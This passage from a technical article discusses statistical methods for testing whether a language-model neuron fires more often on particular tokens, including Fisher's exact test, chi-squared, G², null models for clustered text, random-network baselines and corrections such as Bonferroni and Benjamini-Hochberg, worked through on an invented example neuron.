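(10,000 / 1,000,000) × (9,999 / 999,999) × (9,998 / 999,998),

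or almost exactly one in a million. The test is "exact" because, as *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* explains, it uses the true distribution of the counts instead of an approximation that holds only for large samples.

A token type's p-value can't be lower than about the base rate raised to the power of the number of times the type occurs. For this neuron, the minimum is 0.01 for a type that occurs once and 0.0001 for a type that occurs twice. A strict threshold, such as one corrected for thousands of comparisons, therefore removes both groups without a separate minimum count.

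The hypergeometric distribution also gives the standard deviation of the count under the null model:

√[n × (F/N) × (1 − F/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1)].

The neuron fired on " the" 750 times, against an expected 500. The standard deviation is 21.7, so the count is 250 / 21.7, or about 11.5, standard deviations above expectation. The exact p-value is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

### Chi-squared and G²

Before computers were fast, exact tests on large counts were impractical, and statisticians used approximations that are still common in software. Both compare the observed count O in each cell of the two-by-two table with the expected count E. Pearson's chi-squared statistic is

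χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

and the log-likelihood statistic, which Dunning brought into the study of word counts in 1993, is

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E).

An empty cell contributes nothing to G². In large samples, G² and Pearson's chi-squared statistic both follow the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when token and firing are unrelated. UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, an online tool from a corpus-linguistics centre at Lancaster University, gives critical values of 3.84 for p < 0.05, 6.63 for p < 0.01 and 15.13 for p < 0.0001.

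UCREL's tool uses a shorter G² formula that includes only the two cells for the word itself. This makes little difference for rare tokens such as " court", which scores 622 instead of 624. The difference is larger for " the", which scores 109 instead of 116. Published G² values are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same formula.

The table below compares the approximations with the exact test. All p-values are one-sided, meaning that they count only results above expectation.

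| Token | Standard deviations above expectation | Exact p | χ² | p from χ² | G² | p from G² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| " the" | 11.5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 133 | 5 × 10⁻³¹ | 116 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| " court" | 58.3 | 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷ | 3,399 | 10⁻⁷⁴⁰ | 624 | 6 × 10⁻¹³⁸ |
| The surname | 18.4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 340 | 4 × 10⁻⁷⁶ | 62 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| " tribunal" | 17.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 297 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁷ | 28 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A type that occurs once and fires | 9.9 | 0.01 | 99 | 10⁻²³ | 9 | 0.001 |

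Chi-squared fails badly for rare tokens. If a token occurs once and the neuron happens to fire on it, a one-in-a-hundred coincidence, the test gives a p-value of 10⁻²³, which would pass any reasonable threshold. The test assumes that the number of firings on a token approximately follows a bell curve, but for a token that occurs once, that number is either 0 or 1. A common rule of thumb is to use chi-squared only if every expected count is at least 5. For this neuron, a token would need to occur at least 500 times, and " court" occurs only 400 times. For a neuron with a base rate of 0.1%, a token would need to occur at least 5,000 times.

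Chi-squared can also be wrong for common tokens if the result is extreme. Its p-value for " the", with 500 expected firings, is several thousand times too small. The error makes no practical difference in that case, but it affects rankings. Chi-squared ranks the surname above " the", whereas the exact test ranks " the" well ahead.

G² is much more accurate. It gives almost the exact p-value for " the" and is within a factor of about three for " court" and the surname. It still overstates significance when the expected count is far below 1. For example, a type that occurs once and has a G² of 9 is well above the 1% threshold of 6.63, although its exact p-value is only just 0.01.

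Computing the exact test for 20,000 tokens is now quick, so there is little reason to approximate p-values. G² is still useful for sorting, because computers typically round p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁸ to zero, so the tokens with the strongest evidence tie.

### Evidence grows with the amount of text

A p-value depends on both the strength of the association and the amount of text. Suppose the neuron fires on 1.5% of the occurrences of " the" and 1% of all positions, however much text is tested. The ratio is then always 1.5, but the p-value for " the" is about 0.0004 in a text of 100,000 positions, 3 × 10⁻²⁷ in a million, and about 10⁻²⁵⁴ in ten million. With enough text, almost any token whose firing rate differs even slightly from the base rate becomes significant, and most tokens' rates probably differ slightly.

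A small p-value is therefore evidence against the null model, but it doesn't show that a preference is strong, and it isn't the probability that the null model is true. These p-values also assume that positions are independent. That matters especially for the surname, whose p-value is 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, because all 12 of its firings are in one document and may amount to little more than a single observation.

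On average, the ratio doesn't grow with the amount of text, but you can't tell from the ratio alone whether it is based on one occurrence or 400.

Roark and Charniak's *Noun-phrase co-occurrence statistics for semi-automatic semantic lexicon construction* gives an example in which a ratio and a significance test rank two word pairs differently. In a million-word text, the words in the first pair occur 40 times each and appear together 20 times. The words in the second pair occur only twice each but always appear together. The ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences is 12,500 for the first pair and 500,000 for the second. Yet the first pair's co-occurrences are far less likely under the null model, with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁰ compared with 2 × 10⁻¹² for the second.

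One program used both kinds of score to expand lists of words, such as vehicles or weapons, from a few examples. It used a simple ratio to choose the words that would guide the next round of searching. Log-likelihood was risky at this stage because it favoured frequent words, and one frequent mistake could fill the list with words from another category. If "artillery" entered the vehicle list, for example, other weapons would follow. The program used log-likelihood for the final ranking because a ratio would have put words seen only once at the top. About a third of its entries for both categories were correct, compared with 17% for an earlier program that used a ratio throughout and ignored words with fewer than six occurrences. The two programs also differed in other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the scores alone.

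### The dispute over keywords in corpus linguistics

Corpus linguists have argued over the same choice for years. They look for *keywords*, words that are unusually frequent in one collection of texts compared with another. Most studies examine only about the top 100, so the order of the list largely determines what the study is about. Linguists have traditionally sorted the list by log-likelihood.

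Gabrielatos and Marchi (2011), in *Keyness*, argued that sorting keywords by log-likelihood is a mistake. Keywords are usually defined by the size of a difference in frequency, but log-likelihood measures how confident we can be that a difference exists. They proposed removing words whose difference is not statistically significant, then sorting the rest by the percentage difference in frequency, which is the frequency ratio minus 1, expressed as a percentage.

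To see how much the choice matters, they compared British broadsheet newspapers from 1993 (96 million words) with those from 2005 (156 million words). "The" had the second-highest log-likelihood of all 4,356 keywords, at 32,366, although its frequency differed by only 9.7%. "Serb" and "British" were next to each other in the log-likelihood ranking, but "Serb" was about 1,500% more frequent in the 1993 papers and "British" only 47%. The top 100 words by log-likelihood and the top 100 by percentage difference had three words in common. In a second comparison, between a collection of one million words and one of six million, the two lists shared 38 words.

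Defenders of log-likelihood reply that the right measure depends on what the researcher wants to find. Log-likelihood tends to pick out fairly common words that characterise a whole type of text, while measures of strength tend to pick out specialised words that may appear in only a few of the texts. Log-likelihood may therefore be more useful to a reader who wants to know what makes a text stand out.

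Ranking by G² also has a mathematical justification. Dividing the full four-cell G² by 2N gives the *mutual information* between token and firing, which measures how much, on average, knowing whether a position holds the token tells you about whether the neuron fires there. If the rates stay the same, every token's G² grows in proportion to the amount of text, so adding text doesn't change the order. The ranking favours tokens that are both common and associated with the firing, rather than merely reflecting sample size.

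Gabrielatos and Marchi's measure, the percentage difference, requires division by zero if a word never occurs in the second collection, so they replaced the zero with 10⁻¹⁹. Every such word then gets an extremely high score and goes to the top of the list. Their significance filter removes the rarest of these words, but the rest are ranked only by their frequency in the first collection.

Some linguists also compute an approximate Bayes factor by subtracting the natural logarithm of the text size from G². For the invented neuron, this means subtracting ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. The score for a type that occurs once falls from 9.2 to −4.6, which on UCREL's scale is positive evidence that there is no association. The score for " the" falls only from 116 to 102, and anything above 10 counts as very strong evidence of an association. The adjustment deals with coincidences but doesn't separate strong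 preferences from weak ones.

Gabrielatos and Marchi's argument is stronger when the goal is to describe a neuron. A list headed by " court" is more informative than one in which " the" comes second, and readers will normally take a higher position to mean a stronger preference. But their method needs either a reliable test to filter the tokens or a measure such as the conservative log ratio, which accounts for uncertainty in the ranking.

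### A filter followed by a ranking

*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) describes this kind of design in a model of proteins. The researchers fixed the set of protein sequences and tested each of 16,384 SAE features for association with a biological function, such as switching genes on. A researcher describing a neuron instead fixes the neuron and tests every token. The two-by-two table is the same, except that it counts whole protein sequences rather than token positions.

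For each feature, they counted the sequences in which it fired, separately for sequences with and without the function. They calculated how many standard deviations the count for sequences with the function was above or below its hypergeometric expectation, converted this to a p-value, and corrected for the number of features. They kept features that had a log odds ratio above 1 and fired in at least 5% of the sequences with the function, and ranked them by log odds ratio.

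The 5% minimum is essential because the researchers obtained their p-values from standard deviations, as chi-squared does, and added 0.5 to each cell of the odds ratio. Without the minimum, a type that occurs once in the invented text would pass both checks, with 9.9 standard deviations and an odds ratio of 297. A token test based on this design should keep a minimum count or use the exact p-value.

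Researchers seem to rarely run significance tests on individual tokens for individual neurons, and more often compare shares without a test. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* takes the 50 pairs of tokens that a neuron separates most clearly and compares their parts of speech with those in a set of Wikipedia articles. One neuron mostly separates past-tense verbs from other tokens, and another separates determiners such as "the". Fifty pairs contain at most 100 tokens, so a category that makes up 2% of the text would appear about twice by chance, and four appearances would double its share.

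Cho and colleagues score a feature by the gap between its highest and second-highest token activations, divided by the highest. They calculated that if activation were divided at random among 20 tokens, 1% of the resulting lists would score above 0.77. Their threshold is well below that, so more than 1% of random lists would pass it. They also require features to meet other criteria.

### A chi-squared test for grammar neurons

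Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, used chi-squared to select neurons associated with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model 2,400 unfinished sentences in which the part of speech of the next word was clear. For each sentence, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the prediction and kept the top 5% in every layer. They then took the 100 neurons that appeared most often for each part of speech in each layer, about 6,600 after removing duplicates.

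Each neuron had four counts, one for each part of speech. Each count recorded how often the neuron was among the top contributors when the next word was that part of speech, not how often the neuron fired when the current word was. The test compared the four counts with the proportions of those parts of speech in the sentences. The researchers kept neurons with p < 0.05, which left 5,228, or 1.1% of the neurons in those layers.

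The researchers considered two versions of the test. The *goodness-of-fit* version uses only the sentences in which the neuron was a top contributor, while the *test of independence* also includes the sentences in which it was not. They found that the two ranked neurons similarly but goodness-of-fit kept fewer, which follows from the formulas. If a neuron is a top contributor in a proportion r of the sentences, the independence statistic equals the goodness-of-fit statistic divided by 1 − r. The independence statistic is therefore twice as large when the proportion is half, and practically the same when it is 1%. An enrichment test should include the non-firing positions, especially if the neuron fires often.

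The chi-squared test was a weak filter, since about 79% of the candidates passed. The researchers had also chosen each candidate because it appeared often for one part of speech in the same sentences used for the test, which makes uneven counts more likely even without a real association. A low p-value also doesn't show whether a neuron appears twice as often before verbs or only 10% more often.

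There is better evidence that the selected neurons matter as a group. A simple classifier, given only which of them were top contributors, predicted the next word's part of speech in new sentences with 84% accuracy on average across layers. Disabling all 5,228 changed the part of speech of the model's next word in 41% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. But the researchers had chosen these neurons partly for their large contributions to predictions, so disabling them would probably do more damage than disabling random ones anyway. Comparing them with the roughly 1,400 candidates that failed the chi-squared test would have shown more clearly what the test added.

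### Keeping the size of the activation

All the tests above treat a weak firing and a strong one alike. In their 2024 study of GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues used a measure that avoids this. They wrote several hundred automatic labels, such as "this token contains a digit" or "this token is a particular word", and calculated how much of the variation in a neuron's activation each label explained:

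variance reduction = 1 − [(1 − β) × σ²(v | y = 0) + β × σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v).

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is 1 where the label applies and 0 elsewhere, β is the share of positions where it applies, and σ² is the variance. The result is 1 if the label predicts the activation perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help predict it. The team applied this measure to neurons that had a close counterpart in models trained from different random starting points. The most common type they found was the unigram neuron, which is active almost only when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most of these neurons were in the first two layers.

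If we replace the activation with 1 for firing and 0 for not firing, variance reduction equals χ² / N. For " court" in the invented text this is 0.34%, because 98.8% of the neuron's firings are on other tokens. If the activation is instead 10 whenever the neuron fires on " court" and 1 whenever it fires on anything else, variance reduction rises to 16%, although the two-by-two table is unchanged. Variance reduction is also small for coincidences. If a type occurs once and the neuron fires on it, that type explains about 0.01% of the variation in firing. However, a few very large activations can dominate the result, and a strong preference for a rare token may produce only a small reduction if the neuron also fires on many other tokens.

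Some more recent measures keep activation size but leave out the base rate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks each feature's tokens by average activation and reports the share of the feature's total activation that falls on the top 30. Across the models and datasets tested, between 30% and 78% of features had more than half of their activation on those tokens. This share measures how concentrated a feature's activation is, but not how much of the text the 30 tokens make up.

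*TopK Language Models* (2025) measures how concentrated a neuron's activation is across the whole vocabulary. It adds up the activation on each token type, divides by the total to get a share p for each type, and calculates the entropy of these shares, much as Tang and colleagues did for languages. However, the entropy can be low just because some tokens are common. A neuron that was equally active at every position would have the same entropy as the text's token frequencies, which could be well below the maximum.

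Comparing each share, p, with the token's share of the text, q, would correct for this. The sum Σ p log(p / q) is zero for a neuron that is equally active everywhere and rises as its activation becomes more concentrated on particular tokens. If every firing counts equally, p / q is the enrichment ratio, and the sum is the average PMI over the neuron's firings.

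## Repeated words, long firing spans and the choice of null model

Fisher's exact test treats every arrangement of a token's occurrences as equally likely, but a surname that appears once in a document will probably appear there again. Many neurons also stay on for a whole passage. If one of these neurons happens to fire throughout a passage that repeats a surname, the test counts each firing on that surname as separate evidence, even though they all come from one coincidence.

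### When tokens and firings both cluster

Suppose the invented text has 1,000 documents of 1,000 positions each. In each of six legal documents, the neuron stays on most of the time, firing at about 800 positions. In the rest, it fires about five times per document on average. The surname occurs 14 times in one of the six legal documents and once in each of 26 other documents. The neuron fires on 12 of those 14 occurrences and on none of the other 26.

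If positions were independent, the p-value would be 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the neuron fires on 80% of the surname's main document, so it would fire on about 11 of 14 tokens picked from it at random. The only remaining coincidence is that this document is one of the six, which has a probability of 6 in 1,000.

The test goes wrong only when both sides cluster. If the surname's occurrences were scattered at random, the hypergeometric distribution would be correct however long the firing spans were. When both cluster, the variance of the count in a long text is roughly the independent value multiplied by

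1 + 2 Σ ρ_T(h) × ρ_F(h),

where ρ_T(h) is the correlation between the token's presence at one position and its presence h positions later, ρ_F(h) is the same correlation for firing, and the sum runs over h = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Small correlations add up if they persist. With values of 0.1 for the token and 0.5 for the firing over 100 positions, the factor is 11, and the standard deviation is more than three times what Fisher's test assumes.

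Linguists have found real cases like the surname example. *Some Proposals towards a More Rigorous Corpus Linguistics* (Gries, 2006) examines ten verbs with similar numbers of imperative uses. Fisher's exact test ranked "fold" and "process" as the most strongly attracted to the imperative, but all 16 imperative uses of "fold" were in one file, as were all 13 of "process". "Hang on", which ranked third, had 17 imperative uses across 12 files.

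### The dispute over whether words are random

Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argued that the problem is significance testing itself. People choose words for a purpose, so the null model is never exactly true, and with enough data a test will always reject it. He compared this to supermarket purchases of cat food and shoe polish, which seem unrelated. Both might vary slightly with the weather, the day of the week or the shopper's income, so a billion shopping trips would probably reveal a correlation. A significant result therefore shows that a relation isn't random in the statistical sense, but the relation may still be arbitrary, with no linguistic reason behind it.

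To demonstrate this, he randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two collections of 410 and compared them word by word with a chi-squared test. If words occurred independently, his measure of discrepancy would average 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 for the rarest group. Because the measure squares differences, the differences for the most common words were about six times as large as independence predicts.

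The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the argument does. Both collections were random halves of the same set of texts, so there was no underlying difference for more data to reveal. The test failed because words cluster within texts, and a test that allows for clustering can avoid that failure. The experiment is close to a worst case for neurons, because each text had at least 20,000 words and went entirely into one collection, as if a neuron switched on or off for a whole book. Clustering will distort the test much less for a neuron that fires on isolated tokens.

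Stefan Gries published a reply the same year. According to *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora* (Bestgen, 2014), Gries objected that Kilgarriff had split the texts only once, so the halves might have differed by chance, and that he had not corrected for testing thousands of words. In a mailing-list message, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation* (2010), Gries summarized his finding that corrected p-values "sometimes do *exactly* what they're supposed to do". He also recommended reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals, which help address Kilgarriff's point about large samples.

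Bestgen tested both objections. He took five collections of English from different countries and randomly reassigned whole texts among them 10,000 times. His significance threshold, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, already allowed for the number of comparisons, so only about ten of the 10,000 runs should have produced any significant words. All of them did, with an average of 577 words per run, or 170 after he removed words concentrated in too few parts of a collection. Gries was right that a single split proves little, but chi-squared still failed when Bestgen repeated the split and corrected the threshold, because a correction for many comparisons works only if each p-value is valid.

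In *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* (2019), Koplenig gives a different reason for linguists to give up these tests. He points out that a test assumes the researcher drew a random sample from a population, not that people choose words at random. Collections of texts are rarely random samples of a language. Evert (2006), in *How Random is a Corpus?*, likewise says the randomness comes from how the corpus is selected. Koplenig's objection is weaker for neurons, because a researcher can often draw documents at random from a large dataset. The p-value then applies to that dataset, but not to English in general. Koplenig still saw a use for some kind of test, and outlined one in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* (2019).

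### Counting documents instead of occurrences

The simplest remedy is to count each document once. The neuron fires on the surname in 1 of the 27 documents that contain it. Suppose that " tribunal" occurs once in each of three legal documents where the neuron fires only occasionally, and that the neuron fires on it each time. The neuron then fires on " tribunal" in 3 of the 3 documents that contain it, so " tribunal" looks like the better candidate, although it has a quarter as many firings as the surname.

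A test can treat each document that contains the token as one observation. Its value is the number of times the neuron fires on the token minus the number expected given the neuron's firing rate in that document. For the surname, this difference is 12 − 11.2, or 0.8, in the main document and almost exactly zero in the other 26. A standard test, such as a t-test, can then check whether the average difference is zero.

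Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, showed how much the choice of sampling unit matters. In a corpus of British fiction, the name "Matilda" appears 408 times in books by men and 169 times in books by women. A chi-squared test, which treats each word as an independent sample, gives p < 0.0001 for the difference. But all 408 uses are in a single novel, and a test that resamples whole texts gives p = 0.78.

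They then ran a broader check, splitting 400 texts at random into two equal groups 500 times and testing 3,302 words each time. Because the groups had no real difference, a valid test's p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values were uneven for 57.6% of words with chi-squared and 65% with the log-likelihood test, compared with 3.6% for the best tests that treated texts as the unit. Fisher's test also assumes that words are independent, so it would probably have done as badly as chi-squared and log-likelihood. For words with 20 to 50 occurrences, however, two of the three text-level tests failed in nearly half of cases, and the version that resamples texts did best.

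Reducing a document to yes or no also discards information. Gries (2021), in *A new approach to (key) keywords analysis*, gives the example of a word that occurs six times in a collection of ten parts. It may occur twice in each of the three largest parts, or four times, once and once in three of the smallest. Both count as three parts, although the first pattern is more even. He prefers a measure called *deviation of proportions*,

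DP = ½ Σ |vᵢ − sᵢ|,

where vᵢ is the share of the word's occurrences in part i and sᵢ is that part's share of the text. DP is 0 for a word spread in proportion to the size of the parts and approaches 1 as it becomes more concentrated. The formula gives 0.52 for the first pattern and 0.87 for the second (Gries prints 0.81, which doesn't match the sizes he lists).

DP is hard to interpret for tokens with few firings. The surname's 12 firings are all in one document and give a DP of 0.999. The three firings on " tribunal" are in three different documents but still give 0.997, because three firings can occur in at most three of the 1,000 documents. Reporting "12 firings in 1 document" and "3 firings in 3 documents" is clearer.

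A dispersion cutoff can't replace a valid test either. When Bestgen made his cutoff very strict, 35% of the random runs still contained a false positive. Only 27 words passed in the real data, many of them very common ones such as "and" and "the".

### Shuffling documents and shifting activations

Resampling whole documents shows how much a ratio depends on any one of them. In this method, called a *bootstrap*, the researcher draws 1,000 documents with replacement from the original 1,000, so some appear several times and others not at all, and then recalculates the ratio. The researcher repeats this many times. The surname's main document is missing from about 37% of the samples, and in those the surname's ratio is zero. A 95% confidence interval for its ratio of 30 therefore starts at zero.

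The bootstrap measures uncertainty about the ratio. A shuffle shows the counts to expect if the token and the firing were unrelated, and those counts depend on what the researcher shuffles.

One method swaps the neuron's activations between documents of the same length, leaves the tokens in place, and recounts the firings on each token. A token's p-value is the share of swaps, counting the original pairing as one, in which the neuron fires on that token at least as often as it does in the original. Because each sequence stays whole, the method preserves both repeated words and long firing spans.

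Another method shifts all the activations within a document by the same random number of positions, chosen separately for each document. If the shift is 300 positions, the activation from position 1 moves to position 301, and activations pushed past the end return to the beginning. This changes the alignment between tokens and activations but preserves the document's total number of firings and its firing spans, except for one span that the wrap-around may cut in two.

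| Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys | Expected firings on the surname | p for the surname |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Shuffle all positions (Fisher's test) | Overall totals | Topic, repetition and firing spans | 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Shuffle positions within each document | Each document's totals | Word order and firing spans | 11.4 | About 0.5 |
| Swap activations between documents | Repetition and firing spans | Any link between a document and its firings | 0.4 | At most about 0.006 |
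| Shift activations within each document | Each document's totals, repetition and firing spans | Alignment of tokens and activations | 11.4 | Above 0.05 |

Swapping leaves the expected count at 0.4 but makes large counts far more likely. Shifting also raises the expected count to 11.4, because it accounts for the neuron being on for most of the surname's main document.

This difference matters for topic words. Suppose that " pursuant" and " court" are spread evenly over the 40 legal documents. About 24 of the 26 firings on " pursuant" then come from the six documents where the neuron stays on. Under swapping, " pursuant" would still be highly significant, because the neuron favours legal documents. Under shifting, as under matching by domain, " pursuant" is no longer enriched but " court" still is. " tribunal" keeps a p-value of one or two in a million under all four models, because a token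 that occurs once per document has no repetition to correct for.

Shifting is usually the better null model for a claim about a particular token, and swapping is usually better for a claim about where in a dataset the neuron tends to fire. Shifting is unsuitable for a neuron that responds to position, such as one that fires only on the first few tokens, because it moves those firings to places where the neuron would never fire. Shifting also can't give a p-value below 0.001 for a token that occurs in only one document of 1,000 positions, since there are only 1,000 possible shifts.

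A related method from Lijffijt and colleagues joins the end of the corpus to its beginning, as a shift does, but then builds random texts by drawing the gaps between a word's occurrences independently. It failed their check for 16.3% of words. They suggest that successive gaps within a text are correlated. A shift would keep any such correlations.

The main drawback of shuffling is the amount of computation it takes. Bestgen calculated that reaching his threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁹ would take about 510 million shuffles. A researcher can save time by running extra shuffles only for the top-ranked tokens. Another way to save time is to record the highest score among all tokens in each shuffle, which also corrects for the number of tokens tested.

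### Whether training produced the enrichment

None of these tests shows that the model learned to respond to " court". An untrained neuron can have enriched tokens too. A model represents each token type by its own list of numbers, called an embedding, and the neuron's input depends on that embedding. Even if every weight is random, the neuron receives a similar input each time the same token occurs. Some tokens will happen to raise its activation, and it will fire on them repeatedly.

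The effect can be large. Suppose that an untrained neuron's activation is the sum of a part fixed by the current token and a part that depends on the context, that both parts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that the threshold makes the neuron fire on 1% of positions. If a token's fixed part is two standard deviations above average, the neuron fires on about 10% of its occurrences, which is 10 times the overall rate. About 2.3% of token types are at least that far above average, or roughly 455 of the 20,000 in the invented text. If such a token occurred 400 times, the neuron would fire on about 40 of those occurrences, where 4 are expected. This result would easily pass a shift test and would appear again in held-out text, because the enrichment is real.

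*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard methods found regions of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several components of these averages correlated at p < 0.05 with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier predicted the sentiment better than chance.

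A correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove those correlations, and the paper calls this the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. To detect these, the researchers run the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

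The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (B + 1), or about 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

Comparing BERT with 100 random copies changed some familiar results. Classifiers trained on each layer of the real BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those trained on the random copies. For parts of speech, only classifiers trained on the middle layers did better than those trained on the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

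In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found something similar for SAE features. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model then described 100 sampled features from each SAE, and the researchers scored how well each description predicted where its feature fired. In many settings, the scores for trained and randomised models were similar.

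One of their controls suggests that token identity is the reason. They kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time it occurred, so the same token no longer had a consistent input. The scores fell almost to chance. Features from the random models also tended to fire on only one or a few token types. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random models. A strong preference for a single token is therefore weak evidence of learning, particularly in a late layer.

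The scores of trained and random models don't always overlap. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues found that such scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues conclude that researchers should run random baselines routinely, not that SAE features are meaningless.

The baseline for an enrichment result must use the same text, minimum occurrence count and base rate. A neuron in the trained model has no counterpart in a random copy, so a researcher can't compare the two neurons' preference for a particular token such as " court". The comparison has to use a statistic that applies to any neuron, such as the number of tokens with a ratio above 10 or the share of firings on the top five tokens. The researcher can then compare the trained neuron's value with the values for neurons in the same layer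 of the random copies.

The result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. If the embeddings are random too, there is no reason for " court" and " tribunal" to excite the same neuron, so finding both at the top of its list suggests that training played a part. But trained embeddings often place related words close together, and a random neuron that takes them as input may respond strongly to both words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar effect with place names in a Pythia model, where a linear model explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. To show that the neuron's own layer learned to group legal words, a researcher has to keep the trained embeddings and randomise the layers above them.

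## Correcting for thousands of comparisons

A valid p-value limits the risk of a false positive for one token. The invented text has 20,000 token types, so even if none of them were related to the neuron, up to 1,000 on average would have p-values below 0.05. Linguists who look for keywords have the same problem on a larger scale. Evert points out in *Measuring Keyness* (2022) that a single analysis may compare the frequencies of hundreds of thousands of words, and that researchers often don't correct for this. At p < 0.001, 200,000 unrelated words would still produce up to 200 false keywords on average.

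### Which comparisons belong to the family

A correction applies to a *family*, the set of comparisons over which the researcher wants to control an error rate. The family should include every comparison that could have led to the claim, not just the ones that did. Testing 20,000 tokens for one neuron makes 20,000 comparisons. If a researcher searches 512 neurons for striking pairs of neuron and token, the family contains 512 × 20,000, or 10.24 million, comparisons, even if the published paper shows only one of the neurons.

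The simplest correction, *Bonferroni*, divides the significance threshold by the size of the family.

| Claim | Comparisons | Cutoff (0.05 ÷ comparisons) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A neuron chosen in advance fires more than expected on a token chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 |
| Some of 512 neurons fire more than expected on " court", chosen in advance | 512 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A neuron chosen in advance fires more than expected on certain tokens | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
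| Certain pairs stand out among all tokens and 512 neurons | 10,240,000 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

The token " tribunal" has a p-value of one in a million. That is significant after correction if the researcher chose the neuron in advance, but not if they found it by searching all 512 neurons.

The choice is less obvious for a researcher who publishes a separate list of tokens for each of the 512 neurons. One option is to control the *false discovery rate* (FDR) separately for each neuron. The FDR is the expected share of false positives among the tokens declared enriched. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, note that controlling the FDR at the same level in several families of tests also controls it overall, as long as the families are large and don't consist only of unrelated cases. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do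 Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, similarly corrected within each task when they selected SAE features associated with a model's answers.

The condition about unrelated cases matters for neurons. Suppose 500 of the 512 neurons have no enriched tokens. With an FDR of 5%, each of them has up to a 5% chance of listing at least one token, so on average up to 25 would have lists that are entirely false. Anyone who then picked out the neurons with just one or two enriched tokens could select mostly these.

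### Four correction procedures

The Bonferroni correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. With 20,000 tests at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ each, the probability of one or more false positives, called the *family-wise error rate*, is at most 5%. This guarantee holds even if the tests depend on one another. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for neurons tied to single concepts in models of tabular data, uses a Bonferroni correction for this reason.

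*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never declares fewer tokens significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 20,000, the next with 0.05 / 19,999 and so on, and stops at the first token that fails. The gain is tiny when most tokens are unrelated to the neuron. After 250 tokens have passed, the cutoff has risen only from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.53 × 10⁻⁶.

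The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* controls the FDR instead. It also sorts the p-values, then finds the largest rank i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × q / m,

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value, m is the number of tests and q is the target rate. It declares that token and every token with a smaller p-value enriched. If it declares 400 of the 20,000 tokens at a target of 5%, the cutoff is 400 × 0.05 / 20,000, or 0.001. That is 400 times Bonferroni's cutoff. The reasoning is that 20,000 unrelated tokens would produce at most about 20 p-values below 0.001, and 20 is 5% of 400. The researcher should therefore expect up to 20 false positives on the list, without knowing which they are.

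Benjamini and Hochberg proved this guarantee for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which a high score for one unrelated token never makes high scores for the others less likely. For all other cases they proposed a stricter version, the *Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure*, which divides q by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

This sum is about 10.5 for 20,000 tests and 16.7 for 10.24 million.

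The table below applies the four procedures to the invented neuron. The numbers of tokens declared overrepresented are also invented, and each cutoff follows from them.

| Procedure | Error rate controlled at 5% | Dependence allowed | Tokens declared | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise | Any | 250 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Holm | Family-wise | Any | 250 | 2.53 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | False discovery | Any | 300 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
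| Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery | None, or positive | 400 | 0.001 |

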